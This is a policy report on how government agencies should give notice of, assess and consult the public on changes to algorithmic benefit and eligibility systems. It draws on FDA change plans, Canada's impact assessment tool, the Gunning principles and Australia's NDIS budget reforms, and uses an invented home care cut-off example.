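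- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the testing will control the risks

In one of FDA's invented examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows the software to be retrained to reduce false alarms, as long as its ability to detect real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained version that meets these terms can go straight into use. In another scenario, the retrained version turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must apply again before marketing the device for that use, because the plan did not cover prediction.

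In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to check it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. This also requires a new application, because the update must follow the planned method as well as achieve the planned result. Selling a device that departs from its approved plan is generally unlawful, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

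*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. It reports that the update had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original device, and that the developers had to confirm it did not perform worse than the previous version within subgroups. The subgroup check would have exposed the county's problem in the worked example.

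*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found predetermined change control plans in only 43 of 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of those plans stated how the manufacturer would notify users. FDA recommends that public documents explain this, but about a quarter of the plans did not, which suggests that approving changes in advance can leave users uninformed.

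#### What would carry over

The home care department could publish a plan to retrain its model every quarter, using the same kinds of data for the same purpose. It might promise that no update would change the result for more than 2 per cent of recipients compared with the last announced version, or raise any county's rate by more than half. The public would comment once, on the plan. Updates within these limits would need only a log entry, while others would need a new notice. FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. A benefits agency should set such criteria before it needs them.

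Two differences call for caution. FDA reviews plans written by others, but the department would be approving its own, so an outside auditor should check that the department stays within the plan's limits. Device plans also mostly concern measurable performance, such as how often an alarm is right. The level of need that should entitle someone to care is a policy question, and no test can show that 61 is a better cut-off than 60. A plan therefore suits routine retraining much better than changes to a cut-off. An agency that asked for approval to move the cut-off anywhere between 55 and 70 would be asking the public to give up its say on the main question.

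### A tiered scheme

Abraham and Bucknall attach different duties to different kinds of change, and Caputo proposes a form of notice for material model changes that is lighter than full notice and comment. The UK regulator's two classes of search change and the tiered filings of utilities follow a similar logic. For a benefits agency, the tiers might look like this, with percentages that are only starting points:

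1. **Log.** Record every change that could alter a result, including vendor updates and new instructions to staff. Give the date, the version, the reason, the official who approved it and the number of results that differ from the last announced version. Publish the log every month.
2. **Notice.** Announce the change before it takes effect if it alters the result for 2 per cent of people, or if people will need different evidence. Do the same for pilots that decide real cases and for bug fixes that take money or help away. Explain the expected effect, including the effect on the communities it will change most.
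3. **Notice with comment.** Invite comments and answer them if the change sets a number or condition that the published rules do not contain, removes an option from staff or gives the system a new purpose. Do so as well if it takes benefits from 1 per cent of recipients, or if it doubles the rate of unfavourable results in any community and affects at least 100 more people there. A plan for future changes also belongs here.

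These tiers would not replace the legal tests for a rule, which may require comments on a smaller change.

Under this scheme, the cut-off change requires public comment because the regulation contains no number. It would require comment anyway because 3.8 per cent of recipients lose their help. The retrained model requires comment because the county's results are out of line, which gives the department a reason to investigate before it publishes anything. It might find that one local office records income differently and that the model has learned to flag the difference as suspicious. If correcting the data brings the county's results back into line, the update may need only a notice.

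An agency can check its thresholds by applying them to its last ten or twenty updates. The thresholds are too low if almost all of those updates would have required public comment, and too high if a change that led to many appeals would only have been recorded in the log.

Someone outside the team that built the update should choose the tier and record why. Ferrario and Hatherley similarly say that the provider remains responsible for classifying an update as below the threshold, and that reviewers can examine that classification later.

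## Writing the notice and the impact assessment

An agency can announce a change and still write a notice that nobody can use, as Arkansas did in 2015. Readers should be able to tell from the notice whether the change will affect them and, if they object, exactly what they are objecting to.

### A weak notice and a strong one

Suppose the home care department announces the move from 60 to 61 like this:

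> **Improvements to home care assessment**
>
> From 1 October we will introduce an enhanced scoring method to improve consistency and direct resources to those with the greatest need. Most clients will see no change. More information is on our website.

The statement about most clients is true, since 48,100 of the 50,000 would keep their care. But the 1,900 people who would lose it have no way to recognise themselves. A stronger version might read:

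> **Proposal to end home care for people who score 60**
>
> We now give home care to people who score 60 or more on the nurse's questionnaire. From 1 October we propose to require 61, without changing the questions or the points for each answer. We need to save $15 million a year. We have no evidence that people who score 60 need less help than we thought. Cutting everyone's hours by about 3 per cent would save a similar amount, and we would like your views on that too. We compared the two cut-offs on all 50,000 current files and found that 1,900 people would lose their care, including 700 who live alone, and nobody would get more care. We would also turn away about 300 new applicants a year whom we would accept today. When two nurses separately assessed the same 400 people, their scores differed by three points or more in 140 cases, so some people would lose care because of which nurse visited.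 Staff cannot make exceptions. You can appeal if the nurse recorded an answer wrongly, but an appeal cannot change the cut-off. We have left out figures for towns where fewer than ten people would lose care, because they could identify someone. Our offices and website have the rest of the comparison, the questionnaire and the points. You can respond by writing to, phoning or visiting any of our offices by 15 June. We will publish our answers to the main points before we decide. If your score is 60, we will also write to you personally.

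Officials may dislike publishing the second version because in it they admit that the reason is money and that the score is imprecise, but commenters need those two facts most. A carers' group can use them to argue for the 3 per cent cut, and the nurses' association can quote the department's own test results.

When a department retrains a model, it has no old and new number to put in the notice's opening sentence, so it has to describe results instead. For the model that selects people for eligibility checks, the department could say how many people each version flags, how many are on both lists and where flags would rise most. It should also say what a flagged person has to send in and by when.

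Some details should not be published. A fraud team, for example, can reasonably withhold its exact warning signs but still publish how many people it expects to flag and how often earlier flags proved wrong. Vendors often claim their software is a trade secret. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, accept that some core parts of a system have commercial value, but doubt that trade secrecy covers the system's existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's own assessment. They advise agencies to settle what can be disclosed before signing a contract, while the vendor still has a reason to agree.

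### How Canada scores a system

The figures in the strong notice would come from an impact assessment. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to complete one for new automated decision systems since April 2020. The directive was issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the rest of the federal government. The senior official in charge of a programme is responsible for its assessment, so departments assess their own systems.

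The directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the tax agency, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to software that makes or supports a decision about someone's rights or interests, even if the software follows fixed rules or only advises an official. It does not apply to software that only automates a calculation or applies a clear criterion from a law, such as a minimum age of 18. If a Canadian department ran the invented home care programme, its software would fall under the directive, because the regulation does not define "substantial need" and the software replaces a judgement about what that means.

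The assessment is an online questionnaire. In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and 41 questions about safeguards carry up to 77. The calculation works like this:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the safeguard points. If they come to at least 80 per cent of the maximum, which means 62 points or more, take 15 per cent off the raw score.
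3. Divide the result by 169. The percentage determines the impact level, from I to IV.

Suppose the home care software gets 13 of 22 points for the project, 9 of 17 for the system, 10 of 15 for the algorithm, 6 of 8 for the type of decision, 35 of 52 for its impact on people and 25 of 55 for its data. The total is 98 points, or 58 per cent, which is Level III. The department has 61 safeguard points, one short of the threshold for reducing the score.

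Suppose the system earns one more point, perhaps by logging certain events. Its raw score falls by 14.7 to 83.3 (49 per cent), and it drops to Level II. The table shows what that changes under the directive's 2023 text.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
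| Notice that software is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person | A person |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of department | Treasury Board |

The secretariat updated the directive in 2025, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes a human final decision as mandatory at the two highest levels. So with one extra safeguard point, the home care department could let software close cases without a person making the final decision. Rewarding safeguards makes sense because it gives departments a reason to adopt them, but good logs don't adequately replace a person who can look at the case.

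The scoring also gives little weight to consultation, which accounts for only 10 of the 77 safeguard points. A department could consult nobody, score 67 on everything else and still qualify for the reduction. The instructions also tell staff who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguard questions, because the department gets less credit, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. A team that has never looked for a problem may get a lower risk score than one that looked and found it.

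The directive requires little at Level I, the lowest level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance work give a raw score of 30 under an older version of the questionnaire. The safeguard score of 29 did not reduce the raw score, but the system was at Level I even without a reduction, so the directive required neither an outside review nor a notice.

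#### When to publish and when to update

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and they publish the second version on the government's open data portal. In 2021 the directive required them to finish the assessment before launch but set no clear deadline for releasing it. Officials reviewing the directive recommended setting one, and since the 2023 amendments departments have had to publish the assessment before launch. The directive sets no minimum interval between publication and launch, however, so a department could publish one day and launch the next. At Level II and above, departments must also notify people that software will be involved in a decision, but unlike the public notice discussed here, this notice need not cover upcoming changes to the software.

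Departments must review each assessment on a schedule and update it when the system's functions or scope change. The scope guide's examples of significant changes include better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients and use for another service. Maintenance, security patches and retraining that does not significantly affect how the model works do not count.

Moving the cut-off from 60 to 61 appears on neither list. The guide treats a change in functionality as significant if it could affect decisions, which ought to cover the new cut-off, but a department could argue that it had only adjusted a setting. Retraining the model is even less likely to count as significant, because the model's capabilities stay the same however many results change.

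### What happened to the comment period

Reisman and colleagues wrote their 2018 proposal for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. They modelled it on the environmental impact statements that US agencies write before major projects. An agency would tell the public about a system before acquiring it, assess its likely effects on different communities and say how outside researchers could examine it. The public would then comment. Anyone who thought the agency had ignored a serious problem could go to an oversight body or a court, which could stop the agency from using the system. The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years, with a lighter version if little had changed.

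The comment period was central to the proposal. Reisman and colleagues contrasted it with Europe's data protection assessments, which organisations did not have to share with the public. They also worried that agencies would treat an assessment as a formality if there were no way to challenge it.

Canada kept the AI Now proposal's assessment and publication but dropped its comment period. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, which cites the proposal, describes the Canadian version as "checklist-style". Instead of taking public comments, departments state in a questionnaire whether they consulted the people whom the system will affect most and those whom it will harm (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). They can answer "no" and explain why.

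Three later schemes also do without a formal comment period.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, and provide human oversight and a route to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The 2024 memorandum it replaced had also required agencies to give the public plain-language notice of these systems.

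Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies and some private organisations, such as lenders that score people's credit, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*).

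The United Kingdom uses transparency records, which are closer to a register than to an assessment. Central government departments fill in a standard form about tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The form covers each tool's purpose, data, risks and human involvement.

| Scheme | What the public sees | Public comment | When to update |
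|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now proposal | The assessment, before the agency commits to the system | Yes, followed by a right to challenge | Regularly, for example every two years |
| Canada | Final results, before launch | No, but departments report whom they consulted | On a schedule, and when functions or scope change |
| M-25-21 | An inventory entry, with no general duty to publish the assessment | Feedback where appropriate, with no set comment period | Periodically |
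| Article 27 | For most public bodies, a summary in an EU database | No | When the facts in the assessment change |
| UK records | A record on a government website | No | When the tool changes significantly |

A department with dozens of small tools would struggle to consult the public on each one, and many of the consultations would attract no replies. That is a good reason to reserve comments for the most serious changes, but it does not explain why a Canadian system at Level IV, where the effects may be irreversible, can go ahead without them.

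### Do agencies comply?

Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, found only 22 published assessments in Canada by August 2024, more than four years after the deadline for compliance, and an official acknowledged that their quality was uneven. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems across 42 departments and agencies in the government's first register of AI systems, released in November 2025.

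These figures don't show that nearly 390 assessments were missing, because their dates differ by more than a year and 86 per cent of the registered systems serve internal users. Many of those systems probably make no decisions about anyone, and others predate the directive. Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many systems the directive covers, and the secretariat seems to have lacked a reliable way to check. In its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, it proposed that departments submit signed compliance reports.

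The United Kingdom had a similarly slow start. The government made transparency records mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records were on the website by January 2025.

There is less evidence on how late the assessments are. Canada's immigration department began testing software that sorts visitor visa applications in 2018, on applications from China and India. The Government of Canada's portal lists the assessment's release date as 21 January 2022, more than three years later. The delay may have been lawful, since the directive does not apply to systems developed before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them.

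The most detailed study of whether such documents help the people concerned is *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). It compared that assessment and its outside review with discussions among visa applicants on Reddit. The official documents described safeguards and limited effects. Applicants couldn't tell how officials had judged their files, so they compared outcomes with one another and guessed. The study also found that the assessment did not adequately account for the effects of long waits, which can separate families or lead to someone losing a job.

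Reddit users are not a fair sample of applicants, and they complain about the whole visa process, not just the sorting software. But the point about waiting is persuasive, because software that sorts applications mainly affects how quickly officials deal with them. An assessment that focuses on the final decision will miss much of what the software does.

*Bureaucratic Silences* finds a related gap in the register. The entries describe what the technology can do but rarely how much discretion staff have, what training they need or how they handle uncertain results. Someone affected by a decision would learn that a system exists, but not how to contest what it did.

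#### Has an assessment ever stopped a system?

Clear cases of an assessment changing a project are very hard to find, partly because of Canada's publication rule. Departments publish the final assessment shortly before launch, so a project that they abandon during design may leave no public record. If an early assessment persuaded a team to add a human check, the published version would list the check without showing that it was a change. Departments could fix this with little effort by publishing the design-stage assessment next to the final one, so that readers could see what had changed.

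Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment might have stopped a predictive policing system in New Orleans. The data company Palantir had given the software to the city's police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the agreement expire after journalists revealed it in 2018. This is decent evidence that publicity can end a project, but it gives little indication of whether the police would have written a candid assessment of software they wanted to keep.

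Older kinds of impact assessment have had mixed results. Reisman and colleagues cite research crediting environmental impact statements with making US agencies more sensitive to environmental harm. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on assessments in many policy areas, reports that officials often do only the minimum and that the assessments often fall short of their aims.

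### The usual failures

The Scottish review cites research showing that officials in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK tended to start regulatory assessments late in policymaking. By then a minister may have announced the policy, or the department may have paid for the software, and officials end up using the assessment to defend that choice. Canada's rule that departments begin assessing at the design stage helps more with systems they build than with finished products they buy, because the main decision about a finished product is whether to buy it. An agency can avoid assessing too late by publishing a first assessment before it signs a contract or accepts a free trial. The assessment should include at least one real alternative, as the strong notice does with the 3 per cent cut.

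**Copying text.** Agencies can sensibly reuse some text from earlier assessments. After a Dutch pilot of fundamental rights assessments, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended streamlining them across public bodies, especially where municipalities use the same algorithm. Article 27 also lets organisations rely on earlier assessments in similar cases. Ten towns can safely share the description of a model and its technical tests, but each needs its own account of the effects on residents, because one town may have many more people living alone or no legal aid office. Reviewers can quickly check for this by looking for figures that could only have come from this programme, such as the 1,900 people or the 700 who live alone. They should send back any assessment that could describe another agency's programme equally well.

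An assessment that was accurate at launch can be misleading two years later if the agency doesn't update it. A recent date on the portal entry doesn't show that the assessment is current, since someone may have corrected only a link or a translation. Canada's questionnaire already includes questions about whether a department logs changes to the model and records which version it used for each decision. The simplest safeguard is to print the model's version number on the front of the assessment and compare it with the log. If the assessment describes version 3 and the agency is deciding cases with version 7, the agency should be able to explain why the old assessment still applies.

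## Running the comment period and answering it

Once the home care department has written a usable notice, it has to decide when to invite comments, how to reach 50,000 older and disabled people, and what to do with their replies. US notice-and-comment law deals mainly with how an agency handles the replies. English courts use a short set of tests that covers the whole process.

### The Gunning principles

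In 1985 a High Court judge found that the London borough of Brent had consulted unfairly about closing schools. In that case, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, he adopted four requirements that a barrister, Stephen Sedley, had put to him:

1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
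3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

English law has no general duty to consult. The tests apply when a statute requires consultation, when an authority has promised it, or when an authority chooses to consult anyway.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed the tests in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014). The national government had abolished a benefit that helped poorer households pay council tax, a local property tax. Councils had to design their own replacements with about 10 per cent less money, and to consult on them. Haringey, in north London, proposed passing the shortfall on to working-age claimants. It wrote to the affected households and gave them about twelve weeks to reply, but implied in its letter that the government's cut left no alternative.

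Haringey could have raised council tax, cut other services or used its reserves. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the consultation was unlawful because the council should have briefly mentioned these options and explained why it had rejected them. Few claimants could have worked them out on their own. But the judges did not order a new consultation because the scheme had been running for well over a year. The ruling therefore did not restore anyone's benefit.

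*Moseley* does not require every authority to list every option. Lord Reed reasoned from the purpose of the particular statute, which was to let residents take part in the decision. Still, *Moseley* is a good reason for the home care department to mention the option of cutting everyone's hours by 3 per cent next to its proposal to move the cut-off to 61.

### Australia's disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for about 750,000 people. Staff at the NDIA, the agency that runs it, use software to draft each person's plan and can then change the draft. In 2024 Parliament allowed a new method called new framework planning. Under it, an assessor interviews the person using a standard tool based on I-CAN, and a fixed method turns the results into a budget.

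The public learned from a newspaper that staff would lose the power to change a plan's budget. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported on an online briefing for several hundred NDIA staff on 13 November 2025. A director told them that the budget was "not a recommendation". The official approving a plan could accept the assessment behind the budget or ask for a new assessment, but could not change the budget itself. The script for these briefings, NDIA's *New Framework Awareness Briefing*, was later released under freedom of information law, marked "For verbal distribution only". Its list of decisions officials would still make includes the length of a plan and who manages the money, but not the size of the budget.

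An NDIA spokesperson told the newspaper that this was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. The spokesperson was right about the interview but did not address the concern about the budget.

Staff also heard that the appeals tribunal would no longer be able to correct a plan itself, only to order a new assessment. That limit matters because, as Lyons notes, the NDIA's decision changed in 73 per cent of tribunal cases in the year to June 2025. Two days after the article appeared, Disability Representative Organisations jointly called for the highest standards of scrutiny and transparency.

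#### What the first round left out

The health department ran a six-week public consultation from 23 January to 6 March 2026. The first people were due to move to the new plans in mid-2026. The method needed eight new rules, and the department published explanatory documents for four of them, on subjects such as notices to participants and limits on spending. It published none on how it would assess needs, calculate budgets, define permitted supports or change plans, and it released no draft wording for any of the eight rules.

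Hall (2026), in *New Framework Planning Rules*, a submission for the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, points out that the four missing rules were the ones that need the agreement of every state and territory. The minister only had to consult those governments on the other four. At a briefing on 5 February, officials said they were "a long way off" publishing the missing rules and would not publish any of them before the consultation closed. If the states did not agree in time, the government would start with temporary rules, which officials believed could last up to five years. Hall also objects that the NDIA was building and testing the system first, so the rules would describe whatever the system could do.

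Other groups made similar complaints. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, was concerned that nobody had validated the assessment tool with autistic people. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission on new framework planning NDIS Rules* (2026) warned that disability organisations would struggle to respond without the details. PWDA (2026), a national disability group, stressed that people needed time and accessible information. In *NDIS Rules*, AHPA, which represents allied health professions, recommended delaying the rollout.

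The department explained that testing was not finished. This is a real difficulty, because the first Gunning test favours consulting early and the second requires detail that an early proposal may lack. Two rounds of consultation can solve it if the first round covers questions that people can already answer. For example, people don't need to see a formula to have a view on whether an official should be able to correct a budget that is obviously too low. But according to Hall, most of the first round's questions were about communication.

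#### What changed and what did not

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026), its report on the first round, counts 1,518 responses, 1,201 from individuals and 317 from organisations. Many asked how assessment results would determine funding and whether algorithms would make the decision. The report concedes that people could comment only on how the missing rules were meant to operate, "rather than how they will work in practice".

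The government moved the start to 1 April 2027 and promised a second round, with material in more formats. It presented the delay as a response to the consultation, which may be partly right. But Barrett's *AI in the NDIS* cites a March 2026 report by the news site Crikey that internal documents had already described the July start as at critical risk, so the government might have had to postpone it even if nobody had commented. The minimum age for the first group also rose from 16 to 18, but the department's papers give no reason for the change.

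The department then published a table of replies, also titled *NDIS rules* (2026). It groups the feedback by theme and gives a response to each, which is more than many agencies do. But some responses are thin. The department "shared" comments about assessors, cultural safety and the transparency of funding decisions with the NDIA, but did not report what the NDIA would do about them. It told people who wanted clarity about automation that software would help process claims and that the rules would set out the budget calculations in detail. It did not address whether staff would be able to change a budget.

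#### The second round

The second consultation ran for eight weeks, from 19 August to 14 October 2026, and covered the four missing subjects. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026) divides funding into 18 categories and explains the general approach to each. For example, a manual wheelchair might have a set market price, while funding for help with daily activities would depend on estimated support hours. The department also released a draft plan and a draft assessment report so people could see what they would receive.

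The department still had not published the calculations. A man who needs help with washing and dressing could learn that his budget would depend on hours, but not how many hours his assessment would give him. The department promised this information "later in 2026", after trying the method in mock assessments with participants. Meanwhile, it asked what would help people understand how a budget is calculated.

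Other changes to the scheme competed for people's attention. On the day the consultation opened, Parliament passed a separate law that immediately limited when people could request a reassessment (NDIA, *Securing the NDIS for future generations*, 2026). Disability Representative Organisations (2026) had complained in June that this law, too, lacked sufficient consultation and modelling. Two weeks before comments closed, the NDIA began reducing some existing budgets (NDIA, *Changes to support budgets from 1 October*, 2026). Someone whose budget had just been cut could easily have confused that cut with the proposal, or had no energy left to respond to it.

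The second round did not settle the formula or who may depart from it. The planned next steps were a report on the responses, more testing, and draft wording for all eight rules later in 2026. With an April 2027 start, people would have at best a few months to comment on the actual calculations. The government has consulted twice and for a reasonable time, but it has not yet met the second Gunning test on the budget method.

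### When to open and for how long

Three American routines have deadlines that people can plan around.

Medicare Advantage is the part of Medicare that private insurers run. The government uses a formula, which it revises regularly, to pay insurers more for members whose diagnoses predict higher costs. By law, the government must announce proposed changes at least 60 days before the final version and allow at least 30 days for comments. The final version is due by the first Monday in April, for payments that start the following January.

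In 2023 the government proposed a new model that would no longer count about 2,000 diagnosis codes. Insurers objected strongly, and the government kept the model but phased it in over three years. In 2024 the new model made up 33 per cent of each score and the old model 67 per cent. Suppose a patient scores 1.20 under the old model and 1.00 under the new one. The blended score for 2024 is 0.67 × 1.20 plus 0.33 × 1.00, or about 1.13. The insurer's payment for that patient falls by between 5 and 6 per cent in the first year, instead of the 17 per cent it would have fallen without the phase-in. A fixed calendar made comment possible here, but the commenters also had the advantage of employing actuaries.

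The second routine determines who is offered a donated organ. Committees of the national transplant network draft changes to the allocation formulas, the network usually invites comments twice a year, and its board votes. Federal regulations then require the network to send enforceable allocation policies to the health secretary at least 60 days before they take effect.

*Voices in the Code* (Robinson, 2022) follows one revision of the kidney formula over about a decade. An early version would have ranked patients largely by how many extra years of life a transplant was likely to give them, which favoured the young. Patients and doctors objected. In 2011 the committee suggested matching most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but dropped that too after the public criticised it and officials raised doubts about age discrimination. The formula that took effect in December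 2014 uses expected survival mainly to allocate the best fifth of kidneys. The comments changed the substance of the algorithm, but during those years the old formula stayed in use even though almost everyone involved wanted to replace it.

Under New York City's POST Act (2020), the police must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before using a new surveillance technology and accept comments for 45 days. They then have another 45 days to consider the comments and publish a final version.

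The police avoided much of this. In 2022 their inspector general reported that they had covered distinct technologies with shared policies, written too generally for readers to learn much about any one tool. When the police introduced a patrol robot and a robotic dog in 2023, they amended existing policies instead of writing new ones. The law requires an amendment when a tool gains a new function, but sets no waiting or comment period for amendments. In 2025 the City Council voted to close some of these gaps. A benefits agency could use the same loophole by describing a new model as an addition to an old one.

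The home care department should probably allow at least six weeks for comments, and eight to twelve would be better for a change that ends people's care. Many recipients will need a relative or support worker to go through the proposal with them. The comment period should start only when the large-print version, the translations and the test results are all available, and should pause over long public holidays. If the budget already counts the $15 million saving, the department has opened the consultation too late to satisfy the first Gunning test.

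### Whom to reach

A department that only publishes a notice will mostly hear from organisations with staff paid to follow such notices. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 US rules on toxic air pollution. Industry submitted 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 4 per cent. The gap was even wider before the proposals came out, when industry averaged 84 recorded contacts with the agency for each rule and public interest groups averaged fewer than one.

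Business comments also seem to have more effect. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules with the final texts. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, but showed no such tendency towards other groups. This does not prove that agencies favour business as such, because companies can afford to send data and suggest precise wording that officials can use, and an agency may sometimes have been planning the change anyway. The practical result is much the same for people on benefits, since few of them can commission an analysis.

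The NDIS consultation did better than most at reaching affected people. About 565 of the 1,201 individuals who responded (47 per cent) were scheme participants. But that is only about one in 1,300 participants, and people who answer a government survey are unlikely to be typical. The department should therefore treat the responses as a source of arguments and experiences, and avoid reporting that "60 per cent of people" support something.

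Formats make some difference. The second round of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning and NDIS Supports Consultation* offered papers at several levels of detail, Easy Read versions with short sentences and pictures, and summaries in Australian Sign Language. People could reply by video or ask for a phone call. Care workers already visit all 50,000 of the home care department's recipients, so they could leave a one-page summary with a freepost reply slip. Someone else should help recipients fill it in, because the workers' own hours depend on the result.

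The department should also write directly to the 1,900 people whose care would end, and pay a few community groups to hold meetings. Public hearings helped bring criticism of Arkansas's formula into the open. The department can then compare the respondents with its caseload. If nobody who lives alone has replied by the fourth week, it still has time to telephone some of them.

### Sorting the responses

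Suppose the department receives 4,000 responses, and 3,100 are copies of one letter against the cut. The copies show that many people care, but they all make the same arguments. One of the other 900 may come from a nurse who has noticed that the questionnaire gives no points for needing help at night. That response could matter more than all the copies, because it identifies an error the department can check.

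Staff can first group identical letters, then label each distinct point as a factual correction, a proposed alternative, a likely effect, or general support or opposition. They should record how many people made each point, but that number should not decide whether the point gets an answer. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the Flood?*, found that the US Environmental Protection Agency was less responsive to mass campaigns than to detailed individual comments. That is defensible for technical questions but less so for deciding who should bear a cut, because a pensioner's preference on that counts as much as an actuary's.

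#### Comments written by software

Fake comments are older than modern AI. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 federal internet rule were fake, including millions that one student submitted with simple software. Those were fairly easy to spot because they reused names and text. In 2019 Max Weiss, another student, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid and submitted them through the official website. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people he later tested could not tell them from human ones. He told the government what he had done and asked it to disregard his comments.

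In June 2025, southern California's regional air quality board narrowly rejected rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that opponents had used an AI-assisted campaign platform to send more than 20,000 comments, and that some of the people staff contacted denied writing the comments sent in their names. The board faced plenty of other opposition, so the comments may not have decided the vote. Using someone's name without permission is still fraud, whether a person or an AI wrote the comment.

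An agency should not discard comments just because they look AI-written. Someone with little education or limited English may use a chatbot to turn their experience into a clear letter, which probably improves the process. Detection tools would also wrongly flag some people. Demanding identification from everyone would be worse, since people who depend on an agency for their care may be afraid to criticise it by name. The agency could instead ask a random sample of named commenters whether they sent the comments, and publish the result. Sending 20,000 generated letters would achieve very little if the agency judges arguments by their content, not by the number of letters making them.

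#### Comments read by software

Governments are also using AI to read the responses. In 2025 the UK government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool proposed themes and sorted the responses into them, and officials checked its work. The government reported that the results were close to those of human analysts. Later that year the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking its work.

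That is a large saving, and a tired official who reads 300 letters a day also makes mistakes. But good average agreement can hide the loss of a rare point, such as the nurse's letter about help at night. Software that groups responses by common themes is especially likely to put that letter under "concerns about the questionnaire". Staff should read a random sample and every response that fits no theme well, and search separately for factual corrections. They should also state how they used the software. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing disclosed only that staff had reviewed the outputs of the "Microsoft tools" that helped develop its report on the first NDIS round, without specifying whether those tools were spreadsheets, language models or something else.

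### What reply the agency owes

US agencies must answer significant comments. The fourth Gunning test requires an authority to consider responses, but does not by itself require a written answer to each. Hall quotes guidance from the UN committee on disability rights that goes further, saying governments should explicitly explain to disability organisations how they considered the organisations' views and why they decided as they did. An agency can do this in one published document that answers each significant point, rather than replying to each person, as long as people can find their own point in it.

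In the home care example, the nurses' association objects that scores depend partly on who visits. A weak reply would be that the department "notes the importance of consistent assessment". A useful one might read:

> We agree that a score of 60 is not reliably different from 61. We will therefore send a second nurse to everyone who scores between 58 and 63 before we end or refuse their care, and use the higher score. This will cost about $1 million a year. We are keeping the new cut-off because the other savings we considered would take hours from people with greater needs.

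The association may still disagree, but it can see what it gained, and it has a specific reason it can challenge. If another body has to decide a point, the reply should name that body and give a date for its answer. Telling people that the agency has passed on their comments, as the Australian department did, leaves them with nobody to ask.

The department should publish its reply before the decision takes effect, next to the original proposal and the responses people have agreed to make public. If the comments lead to a very different plan, such as a cut-off of 65, it should consult again, because nobody has had the chance to object to that number. It should also rerun the comparison on all 50,000 files, since a second visit for borderline cases would change how many people lose care.

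### Adding a panel of affected people

A comment period starts only once there is a proposal to publish, and it allows little conversation. A standing panel can see rough versions earlier and ask follow-up questions. A 2024 federal rule requires US states to set up councils of people with experience of Medicaid, their relatives and their carers, and some members must also sit on the state's main advisory committee. A similar council could have told Arkansas in 2015 how its formula would affect people who cannot get out of bed alone.

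Australia already had a body of this kind. According to the Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS Insights 2025 2026*, the NDIS Reform Advisory Committee has two disability advocates as co-chairs, eight members nominated by governments and three from the community. It began meeting in August 2025 and received briefings on new framework planning. The committee may have influenced the design in ways that outsiders cannot see, but the public consultation that opened five months after its first meeting still lacked the main document, the budget method.

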